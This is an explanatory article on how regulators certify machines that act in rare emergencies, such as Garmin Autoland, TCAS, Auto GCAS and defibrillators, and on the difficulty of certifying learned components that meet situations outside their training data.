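# Certifying machines that decide in rare emergencies, and the role of human override

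## Safety certification, learned systems and emergencies

Safety certification is a regulator's formal finding, based on evidence, that a system meets the safety requirements for a stated use. Civil aviation relies on it heavily, and Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, credit rigorous certification with keeping flying among the safest ways to travel for decades. The practice developed for equipment whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance. Some newer machines choose and carry out an action in an emergency without waiting for a person's approval. Some also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. Regulators have to decide what evidence would justify certifying such machines and how much weight to give a person's power to override them, meaning to stop, replace or redirect their actions.

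### What a certificate covers

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. The U.S. Code (2019), under *Type certificates*, requires the FAA to issue the certificate once it finds that the product is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issue of type certificate*, the applicant must submit the design, test reports and the computations that show compliance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate* section makes the operating limitations part of the certificate, so the FAA's finding covers the aircraft only as flown within those limits.

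A type certificate covers a design, so other certificates are needed for the aircraft built from it. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, describe a production certificate for the manufacturer's ability to build the approved design and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built. A modified design needs a supplemental type certificate. After delivery, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the certificate holder to report certain failures, malfunctions and defects, and the FAA can order corrections across a whole fleet.

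### How aviation sets its targets

The main evidence about an aircraft's equipment is a system safety assessment, which the Federal Register (2024) defines as a structured process for identifying the risks in a design and showing that the systems meet their safety requirements. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and rank each resulting "failure condition" by the severity of its effect. The rank determines how often the condition is allowed to occur. The figures below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule.

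| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed probability in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
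| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. At the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a given catastrophic condition would occur an average of 0.09 times in those hours. This matches the FAA's description of an "extremely improbable" condition as one that nobody expects to see in the entire life of all aircraft of the type. The limit applies separately to each of an aircraft's many possible catastrophic conditions.

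Engineers reach numbers this small by multiplying larger ones. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a flight lasts 2.5 hours and disaster requires two faults together. The first fault arises at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. The second arises at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already present is 4 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁹ per flight. The design still does not comply, because the FAA separately limits the chance of such a hidden fault to 10⁻³.

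Multiplying the probabilities of faults also assumes that the faults are independent. If the applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure, and it forbids any single failure from leading to catastrophe, generally regardless of how unlikely that failure is. The FAA is also cautious about the probability figures, which date from the Concorde programme, apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards, and are not goals for the accident rate. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not make a design acceptable if experience indicates that a catastrophic condition can occur.

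Design mistakes need different treatment because, unlike a valve that wears out at some rate, an error in a program is present from the first flight and produces the same wrong output whenever the triggering inputs arrive. For simple equipment, engineers can find such errors by exhaustive testing. The FAA accepts that for complex, integrated systems this may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system might enter, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. It therefore asks for development assurance, which is disciplined work on requirements, design and verification. The rigour required depends on how much harm a malfunction could do, and ranges from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, for functions with no effect on safety.

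Luettig and colleagues give an example of a function whose failure is more serious in some uses than in others. Their system uses a neural network to recognise which lamp someone has connected to a socket. If it recognises nothing and the cabin lights stay off, the failure has no safety effect, because the emergency lighting still works. If the same failure keeps the emergency lights off, it is hazardous. Mistaking another device for a lamp could start a fire, which is catastrophic. They therefore place emergency lighting at level A and ordinary cabin lighting at level D.

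The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error, so the safety analysis does not assign one. Where safety depends on crew action, the applicant must verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis assumes the crew will take the required action. If the crew could not manage it, the designer must change the task or the system. The analysis therefore either relies on human intervention completely or does not count it at all. This is awkward for a machine whose safety depends on human override, because the FAA's own definition of a hazardous condition includes distress or workload so great that the crew cannot be relied on to perform their tasks accurately or completely.

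### Why a trained network does not fit the method

To write conventional software, engineers start from what the aircraft must do, divide that into requirements for each system and then for each program, and write code to satisfy them. A reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights, which a training procedure adjusted until the outputs matched a collection of examples. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, and an inspector who read them all would learn little about how the network handles fog. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this as a problem of specification. The data specify what a learned component should do, and since nobody can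 collect an example of every possible input, the specification is always incomplete. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. A network can also learn the wrong pattern, as did a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear.

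In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. In response, it directs much of the scrutiny to the data and the training process, an approach it calls learning assurance.

Developers who cannot offer a line-by-line trace can still present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence for every safety claim and reasoning that connects the two. For a machine that lands an aircraft when the pilot collapses, the top claim might be that it does so with acceptable risk. Narrower claims would support that one: the machine starts only when needed, picks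 a runway within reach, and flies the approach within the aircraft's limits. Flight tests might support one of these claims and simulation another. A reviewer can then challenge weak points in the argument, for instance by asking whether the simulated crosswinds resemble real ones. A safety case can include evidence that would not fit in a checklist of code reviews, but its argument can be coherent and still omit a hazard that nobody thought of.

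### Stages of a decision and levels of AI

How much a regulator needs to know about a machine depends partly on how much of the decision the machine makes. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that automation can take over four kinds of function, modelled on the stages of human information processing: gathering information, analysing it, choosing among alternatives, and acting. If an aircraft loses cabin pressure, for example, sensors register the drop. People or machines must then work out that the pilots may soon lose consciousness, choose between continuing and descending, and fly the descent. An advisory system informs or recommends and leaves the action to a person, while a deciding system selects the action and carries it out without waiting for approval.

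Soudain's *Concept Paper*, EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, starts from these four stages and adds the question of who holds authority, defined as the ability to decide without the other party's approval. The table gives the resulting levels and EASA's description of level 0.

| Level | What the system does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0: background information | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Does not arise |
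| 1A: augmentation | Helps a person gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B: assistance | Helps a person choose | Full |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically under direction; the person can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions while the person actively monitors and can intervene in every action | Partial |
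| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts; the person can override selected decisions after an alert | Limited |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no person involved | None |

The step from advising to deciding falls roughly between levels 1 and 2. At level 1 the person implements every action, and from level 2 the system can select and implement actions by itself. A system keeps a single level, the highest its full capability reaches, so one that advised for ten thousand hours and took control for ten minutes would be classified by what it did in those ten minutes. The scale in the 2024 guidance covers only systems that contain machine learning, so a machine built entirely from written rules could make every decision in an emergency and have no AI level.

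EASA decides how much evidence it wants using both AI levels, which measure authority, and assurance levels, which measure potential harm. It has started cautiously on both. Soudain states that EASA will initially accept no learned component that includes items at assurance levels A or B, the two strictest, and the 2024 guidance stops at AI level 2. Level 3 was added only in a draft that EASA (2026) released in June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. The draft covers operations in which the person is remote or absent.

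### The problem of emergencies

A machine that can decide is most valuable in emergencies, when there may be no one else to decide, such as when the only pilot loses consciousness. But emergencies are also the cases for which its developers have the least data. The National Academies observe that machine learning tends to favour common cases and makes more mistakes on uncommon ones, because training lowers the overall error rate by giving up accuracy where examples are few. These mistakes can be undetectable in the overall rate. If emergencies make up one in 100,000 test cases, a network that gets every one of them wrong loses a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy. Real examples of rare dangers are hard to collect, so developers often simulate them, which introduces a mismatch between the simulation and the real world.

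The FAA lists accepted probabilities for various conditions that applicants may use in their calculations, but it lists none for flight into icing worse than the aircraft's certified limits. An applicant who wants to assume a probability below 1 for such icing must justify it. This strict rule is sensible for a danger that someone has already identified, but it helps less with a learned component, where the input that causes trouble may be a combination of circumstances that nobody has listed.

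At levels 2 and 3A, the design gives a supervising person authority to intervene, but that person is least prepared to do so in an emergency. Someone who has spent hours watching a machine work correctly may have only seconds to notice that it no longer does, understand why, and act. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks authorities to check whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

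Machines that decide in rare emergencies can perform very differently. On 20 December 2025, a King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, landed itself in an emergency, while robotaxis stalled in the streets of San Francisco during a blackout.

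## Machines already certified to act in emergencies

The system that landed the King Air is one of the few that regulators have approved to act in an emergency. These systems differ widely in how much they leave to a person. The collision-avoidance computer in an airliner, one of the most familiar, falls almost exactly between advising and deciding.

### Collision advisories

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. If one is coming too near, TCAS alerts the crew. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, instructing the crew to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend.

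TCAS is formally an advisory system, since the pilot moves the controls. But the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, tells pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This applies even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite, as happened before the 2002 collision over Überlingen. Pilots have about five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, which is too little time to check the computer's choice.

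Airbus automated the pilot's response to the advisory, and EASA first certified this function on the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on, it flies the advisory itself, and the pilot can disconnect it at any moment. Otherwise, the display guides the pilot through the manoeuvre. The function turns an advisory system into a deciding one, but the logic that picks the manoeuvre stays the same. Automation also removes a source of error, because startled pilots may react late or pull too hard. Whether a machine advises or decides is a poor guide to how good its choices must be, because a pilot who has to obey within five seconds will probably carry out a bad advisory too.

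### How Garmin Autoland works

Autoland makes many more choices than TCAS. Garmin built it for light aircraft and small business jets, which often fly with a single pilot, and it was first certified in May 2020. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, traces the idea to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew for nearly four hours without its pilots answering the radio. It then crashed, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and five others.

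A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start automatically. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists the automatic triggers as loss of cabin pressure, a long period without pilot activity, and flight so unstable that the autopilot has had to hold the aircraft level for some time. To give someone time to cancel, Autoland waits up to 10 seconds after a button press and two minutes after an automatic trigger before taking control.

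If the cabin loses pressure, Emergency Descent Mode, a separate function, acts first. By default it turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet. If nobody has switched it off by then, Autoland starts. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, Autoland first checks whether the pilot responds.

Once active, Autoland sets the transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a mayday on the last frequency the pilot used. It normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic. It searches for an airport within 200 nautical miles or the aircraft's remaining range, whichever is less, and ranks the candidates by factors such as runway length, wind and weather. The airport must have a published satellite-navigation approach. Autoland ranks airports with a control tower higher, and the Civil Aviation Authority notes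 that it is unlikely to pick one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year.

A second message reports "pilot incapacitation" and gives the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and the minutes to landing. Autoland repeats its messages on the emergency frequency every five minutes and, near the airport, on the local frequency every 90 seconds. Screens and a recorded voice tell the passengers what is happening. Passengers in the front seats must keep their hands and feet clear of the controls, which move by themselves (Franklin, 2021, *Emergency Autoland*, EASA website).

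Autoland flies the approach using satellite navigation and a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. It raises the nose for touchdown, brakes to a stop on the runway centreline and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines. A pilot can cancel it at any point with one press of the autopilot key or the disconnect button. If someone cancels it by accident, the display shows passengers how to restart it, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*.

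Several limits follow from the assumption that nobody else can fly. Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again, even if something is blocking the runway. It does not take instructions from controllers, and older software versions may choose a closed runway. If the satellite signal disappears, the aircraft flies straight on until the signal returns. Autoland also does not detect other aircraft or respond to TCAS advisories. The TCAS on a conflicting aircraft is designed for cooperation between the two aircraft, so its crew may receive one instruction and then its reverse.

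### Why regulators accepted it

Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, but the established standards for automatic landing require two or three copies of the autopilot, altimeter and navigation equipment, and a suitably equipped airport. Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that meeting the full requirements would have put Autoland out of reach for most small aircraft. Garmin argued for lower reliability standards because a flight that has lost its only pilot will probably end badly without Autoland. The FAA and EASA largely agreed. Garmin would not specify which requirements they relaxed or what assurance level the software met, and the FAA gave no specifics either, so outsiders cannot judge how much the regulators conceded.

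Garmin still had to do extensive flight tests and analyze possible failures. Under the approval, the King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation and prohibits its use in normal operations. In a 2020 webinar covered by Aviation Today, the FAA's Wes Ryan said the key to certification had been limiting where and how the system could be used.

### The King Air landing

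On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The aircraft dated from 1984 and was retrofitted with Autoland in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, announcing that its pilot was incapacitated.

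Both pilots were conscious but left Autoland on. Their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, explained why in a statement that AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* prints in full. The company said the pilots were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and faced the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems. It also said they were ready to take over if anything went wrong. The pilots themselves had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its report.

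Garmin deliberately made the design all-or-nothing because it expected the people on board to be passengers who might touch the wrong thing. Anna Dietrich, an automation consultant, told The Air Current that fully automating a function is generally safer because it reduces human-machine interaction errors, such as a pilot entering a command in the wrong mode. But the design also restricts a capable crew. A pilot aboard the King Air reported being able to talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else on the radio replied that changing frequency would mean cancelling Autoland. The tower controller treated the plane as an aircraft without a radio and cleared it to land on any runway.

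It is also unclear whether the crew were allowed to use Autoland in this way. The FAA had not certified it for their situation, although the agency told The Air Current that partly incapacitated pilots may activate it. Buffalo River instead relied on the rule that lets the pilot in command depart from any regulation as far as an emergency requires.

The FAA said it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was gathering information to decide whether to investigate (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*). As of mid-October 2026, neither agency appears to have published findings. Straub acknowledged that Garmin was learning from the event.

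The fleet has grown quickly since then. Sweeney and Ali reported more than 1,700 equipped aircraft in December 2025, and AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* put the figure above 2,500 the following October, across more than 15 models. One of the newest is the Pilatus PC-12 PRO. Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, reports that both agencies approved Autoland for it. Yet Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counts only one recorded real-world activation.

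That count appears to leave out flights in which the pilot landed the aircraft. AVweb's *Mystery In-Flight Strike Leads To Autoland Activation* describes an NTSB preliminary report on a Cirrus jet near Austin, Texas. Something hit the windshield, Autoland activated twice without a command, and the uninjured pilot landed safely. Autoland has therefore completed one real emergency landing, while two conscious pilots watched. Nobody has yet recorded a case in which it rescued passengers whose pilot was incapacitated, which is the emergency Garmin designed it for.

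### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter jets has a stronger record. The U.S. Air Force began fielding it on the F-16 in 2014 to protect pilots who lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot.

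The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions, even though the last is the system's purpose. The software should stay inactive when its data may be unreliable, because a violent manoeuvre at the wrong moment could destroy a healthy aircraft. It must not impede fighter pilots because they dive at the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last second or two, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and its designers accept that it will not prevent some crashes. Pilots can also override a recovery once it has begun.

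By the early 2020s the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. In a 2016 cockpit recording, a student passes out in a turn and his F-16 dives. His instructor shouts at him to recover, and the system pulls the aircraft up. Saves like this are better evidence that automation prevented a crash than the King Air landing is, because Auto GCAS acts only when a crash is seconds away. The King Air's two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and might well have landed it themselves.

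### Defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator makes a narrower decision, which is whether to treat a heart with an electric shock. A rescuer sticks two pads to the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the device analyses the heart's electrical rhythm. A shock can restore a normal beat in ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping blood. It does not help a heart with no electrical activity, and it can harm one that is beating normally.

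Most public defibrillators charge only if they detect a shockable rhythm, and the rescuer then presses a button to deliver the shock. The rescuer can withhold a shock the device recommends but cannot give one it doesn't recommend, so the device effectively makes the decision when it detects no shockable rhythm. Fully automatic models warn people to stand clear and then deliver the shock themselves.

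The American Heart Association's 1997 recommendations for automated external defibrillators set performance goals for each type of heart rhythm. The goals are for sensitivity, the share of shockable rhythms the device recognises, and specificity, the share of non-shockable rhythms for which it withholds a shock.

| Rhythm | Minimum number of test recordings | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | 200 | Sensitivity above 90% |
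| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | 50 | Sensitivity above 75% |
| Normal rhythm | 100 | Specificity above 99% |
| No electrical activity | 100 | Specificity above 95% |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | 30 | Specificity above 95% |

The strictest goal protects people with a normal rhythm, such as someone who has only fainted. Suppose rescuers attach a device to 1,000 people, 300 in coarse fibrillation and 700 with no electrical activity in the heart. A device that only just met the goals would miss 30 of the people in fibrillation and recommend a useless shock for 35 of the others. Aviation regulators would never accept an error rate of one in ten for a function that lives depend on. It is tolerable here because an untreated person in fibrillation will almost certainly die, and because the device repeats its analysis every few minutes.

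Developers can also test these goals directly, because hospitals and ambulance services have recorded thousands of cardiac arrests, which are rare for any one person but common across a population. Garmin has no comparable collection of records from flights with unconscious pilots.

### Whether these features survive in a learned system

All of these machines have a narrow trigger, a small set of actions, and logic that engineers can specify and test, and they act when disaster is otherwise likely. Each of these features made certification easier. A learned system that handles many kinds of emergencies would have some of these features only in part.

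Autoland cannot detect pilot incapacitation directly, so it relies on signs such as lost cabin pressure and a lack of pilot activity. The King Air met these conditions with two pilots awake. Engineers could put a simple, narrow trigger like this in front of a learned component so that the component never runs in normal flight. They cannot do so for a machine that works all the time, such as a robotaxi, which has to recognise the emergency itself, perhaps with the same learned components that are misreading the scene.

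These machines choose from very few actions. Auto GCAS has one basic manoeuvre, and a defibrillator either permits a shock or refuses it. Engineers can similarly restrict a learned system to a short list of actions verified in advance, or have a simpler controller take over when the system's output breaks a rule. But a short list removes much of the reason for using a general system. Autoland, for example, cannot abort a landing if the runway is blocked, and each option Garmin added would create more combinations to test.

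**Engineered logic.** People disagree on whether Autoland is artificial intelligence. The OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, calls it an AI system, while The Air Current calls it deterministic, meaning that it performs repeatably. A trained network can also give the same output for the same input once its weights stop changing. The main difficulty with learned components is that engineers lose the ability to trace an output to a requirement. Garmin needed an explainable method of choosing an airport, and a trained network would not readily provide one.

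The defibrillator shows that traceability is not always essential. Its performance goals are set for results on recorded heart rhythms, so a tester could apply them to a learned classifier as easily as to hand-written rules. Testing by results works here because the input is narrow, the answer is yes or no, and there are many examples. A general system for rare emergencies has none of these advantages.

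**Disaster as the alternative.** Relaxed standards were justified for Autoland mainly because a plane whose only pilot has collapsed would probably crash without it. Of the features that justified those standards, this is the easiest to lose in other emergencies. The reliability a machine needs depends on how well the people on board would do without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of every 100 flights crash after their only pilot collapses, and that Autoland fails in one landing out of 100. Using it cuts the risk by a factor of 90. But if two conscious pilots with a pressure problem would crash only once in 10,000 flights, the same Autoland would make their flight 100 times more dangerous.

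A pilot's collapse does not always lead to a crash. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that a passenger safely landed a King Air C90A in 2024 after its pilot had a fatal cardiac arrest. One case does little to weaken Garmin's argument, but the argument fails when a machine intervenes in a flight that was going well. Boeing's MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, had a narrow trigger, one basic action and engineered logic, but it pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings, and two aircraft crashed.

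A general system would act in mild situations as well as desperate ones, and in the mild ones it would need to be about as reliable as equipment for normal use. Because Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for routine use in every phase of flight, it designs the system to meet the safety requirements for small aeroplanes and the existing automatic-landing standards, The Air Current reports. Ryan, the FAA official, described emergency use as a first step towards using such technology more regularly. Emergencies may show regulators how the technology behaves, but approving a system because disaster was otherwise likely is no reason to accept the same failure rate on an ordinary flight.

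## Situations a system has not seen, and whether it can notice them

Garmin's engineers decided in advance which signs would start Autoland. A system for emergencies in general would need to detect when a flight or drive has left the conditions its developers prepared it for. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the system's training and test data, so the system may perform differently on it than it did in testing. People use the term for several problems, and a method that handles one may not help with another.

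### Four kinds of unfamiliar situation

A network may handle a rare situation badly even when its training data contain a few examples, because training favours common cases. The National Academies note that such errors can become more frequent even if the system meets no new kinds of situation. For example, if a hospital for military veterans adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital, conditions that were rare in the training data may be common among its patients, which raises the error rate.

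In other cases the situation is familiar, but the inputs differ from those in training. A network trained on clear pictures may miss a stop sign in heavy snow. The National Academies also describe a robot whose success at grasping objects drops drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. Training in simulation creates a similar mismatch with real inputs.

A new kind of event has no examples in the data. For example, a self-driving car may meet a type of vehicle that reached the market after the car was trained. The National Academies use the term "open world" for a setting where this keeps happening. Developers of a system for such a setting need to keep detecting new kinds of events, collecting data on them and retraining the system.

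Conditions can also fall outside the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the developer declares that the system will work. If a developer declares a car fit only for freeways by day, night is outside the ODD even if the training data include a million miles of night driving. A new type of vehicle on a freeway at noon would be within the ODD, though the training data contain no examples of it. Regulators can base approval on an ODD, but the car must then detect when it has left those conditions. Satellite positioning can confirm that it is on a freeway, but detecting fog or fading light may require a learned component, which makes errors of its own.

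| Kind of situation | In the training data? | Within the ODD? | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but represented | Yes, in small numbers | Usually | Collect more examples, or give them more weight in training |
| Shifted input | Yes, but in a different form | Usually | Train on more varied data |
| New kind of event | No | Often | Detect it, act cautiously, retrain later |
| Outside the ODD | Possibly | No | Detect the departure, then stop or refuse to start |

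### United 232 and US Airways 1549

Real emergencies do not always fit one row of the table. On 19 July 1989, United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, was cruising at 37,000 feet when the fan disk in its tail engine broke apart. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, so that no single event would disable all three. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) found that fragments had cut the lines of two systems and that the engine's failure had torn away parts of the third.

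The crew could now steer only by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. An off-duty training captain travelling as a passenger worked the throttles, one in each hand. The aircraft kept pitching up and down about once a minute, and a change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect. Forty-four minutes after the engine failed, the DC-10 reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, at about 215 knots and broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

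Whether an event is new depends on whose data one checks. A total loss of hydraulics was new to the DC-10's manufacturer, the FAA and the airline, which had all considered it too remote to need a procedure. In the whole industry's records, it was rare but represented. The NTSB's review counted 203 cases between 1976 and 1983 in which parts escaped from an airliner's engine. In 1981, debris from the tail engine of a Lockheed L-1011 disabled three of its four hydraulic systems. In 1985, a Boeing 747 lost all four after a bulkhead gave way, and its crew also tried to steer with the engines before a crash that killed more than 500 people. The DC-10 flight would also have stayed within any ODD that listed only weather, altitude and route.

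The emergency on US Airways flight 1549 combined familiar events. On 15 January 2009, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. According to FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the aircraft climbed no higher than about 3,060 feet. The first officer began the checklist for a failure of both engines, but the aircraft was too slow for the best chance of a restart and too low to gain speed by diving. The captain ditched in the Hudson River. NTSB (2010) reports that all 155 people on board got out, five with serious injuries.

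The people who wrote the procedures were familiar with both double engine failure and flight at 3,000 feet, but the crew had no checklist for the two together. The NTSB found that the crew would have been more likely to complete a checklist that addressed a failure at low altitude, and recommended that the FAA require one. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) raises the same problem for neural networks. Suppose each of two features can take the value A or B, and the training data contain every pairing except B with B. It is unclear whether that pairing should count as out-of-distribution (OOD), especially if the network handles it well. The paper proposes withholding some combinations from training, then testing the network on them. This check is sensible, but the number of combinations grows so fast that engineers can withhold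 only a few.

Both crews noticed the emergency easily but had difficulty knowing what to do. On United 232, the hydraulic gauges read zero. After the accident, the NTSB had airline captains, instructors and test pilots fly the damaged DC-10 in a simulator. They could control the speed, direction or touchdown point separately, but found it virtually impossible to control everything at once. The NTSB concluded that training would not have helped a crew land successfully.

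An alarm for unfamiliar situations would have given either crew almost no new information. On flight 1549, more detailed information might have helped. In a letter after the accident, the NTSB said that engine sensors of the time could detect a problem but could not identify the type of damage or recommend a response. The captain's choices mattered a great deal. He started the auxiliary power unit without finishing the checklist, which kept the Airbus's stall protection working, and the NTSB judged that ditching gave the best chance of survival. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* also credits survival partly to the rafts for long flights over water that the aircraft happened to carry, though the rules did not require them.

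### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), covers dangers that arise even when every part of a car works as designed. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a function's specification or limits in its performance. For example, a working camera can fail to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard applies to emergency intervention systems as well as to automated driving. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers component faults. The engineering company itemis points out that duplicating a part, the usual protection against faults, does not help with a performance limit. A second camera of the same type, for instance, would also be dazzled by the sun.

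ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples here are for automatic emergency braking.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a pedestrian steps out in clear daylight and the car brakes | Area 4: something nobody considered happens, and the car copes anyway |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: low sun hides a pedestrian, as engineers found in testing | Area 3: something nobody considered happens, and the car fails to brake |

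Developers try to reduce both known and unknown hazards. For a known hazard, they can improve the function, make its specification more precise or restrict where the car may use it. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and road testing. Ansys' *What is SOTIF* describes the priority as converting unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, which engineers can then work on.

"Known" here means known to the developers. They may know that low sun blinds the camera even though the car cannot detect when this happens. Knowing about a scenario also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. People in the industry knew that an aircraft could lose all its hydraulics, because one had, but those responsible for the DC-10 judged the danger too remote to prepare for.

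### Estimating what remains unseen

Developers cannot list the scenarios in Areas 3 and 4, but they can estimate how often one will turn up. I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Sort all observations into types, count the types that have appeared exactly once, and divide by the total number of observations:

Chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

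If a fleet of cars records 10,000 situations and 400 types appear only once, the chance that the next situation is of a new type is about 400 / 10,000, or 4%.

This works because each of the 400 single sightings would be new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999 records. Any of the remaining 9,600 records would not be new, because the others include at least one more of its type.

The estimate assumes that the next situation comes from the same mix as the earlier ones. This assumption fails when a fleet moves from Phoenix to Oslo and meets snow, or when a new model of electric scooter appears. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide situations into types. If they split "cyclist" into "cyclist with trailer", "cyclist with dog" and so on, more types will have been seen only once, even though the roads are the same.

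Good–Turing also estimates only the chance that a situation is new, not the chance that it is dangerous. If one new situation in 1,000 were hazardous, a 4% chance of novelty would mean one unknown hazard in every 25,000 situations, but engineers cannot tell from the count of single sightings whether the hazardous share is one in 1,000 or one in ten. Very rare types can be missing from the count altogether. One that occurs once in 100,000 situations has a 90% chance of being absent from 10,000 records. The method is most useful for showing that a developer has not tested enough, because a high estimate is good evidence that much remains unseen. Engineers can conclude little about the rarest emergencies from a low estimate.

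### How detectors work

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a novelty score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the network's confidence. A classifier produces a number, called a logit, for each possible label, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. If the highest probability is low, the detector treats the input as unfamiliar.

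Softmax considers only the differences between logits, and this discards useful information. Suppose one image produces logits of 12, 4 and 3 for car, lorry and bicycle, and another produces 3, −5 and −6. The differences are identical, so the network assigns "car" a probability of 99.95% both times. But the second image produced much weaker evidence for every label. The energy score keeps this information:

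Energy = −log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K)

Here z₁ to z_K are the logits. The first image has an energy of about −12 and the second about −3, and the detector treats higher energy as a sign of novelty. However, an unfamiliar image can also produce large logits, which give it low energy.

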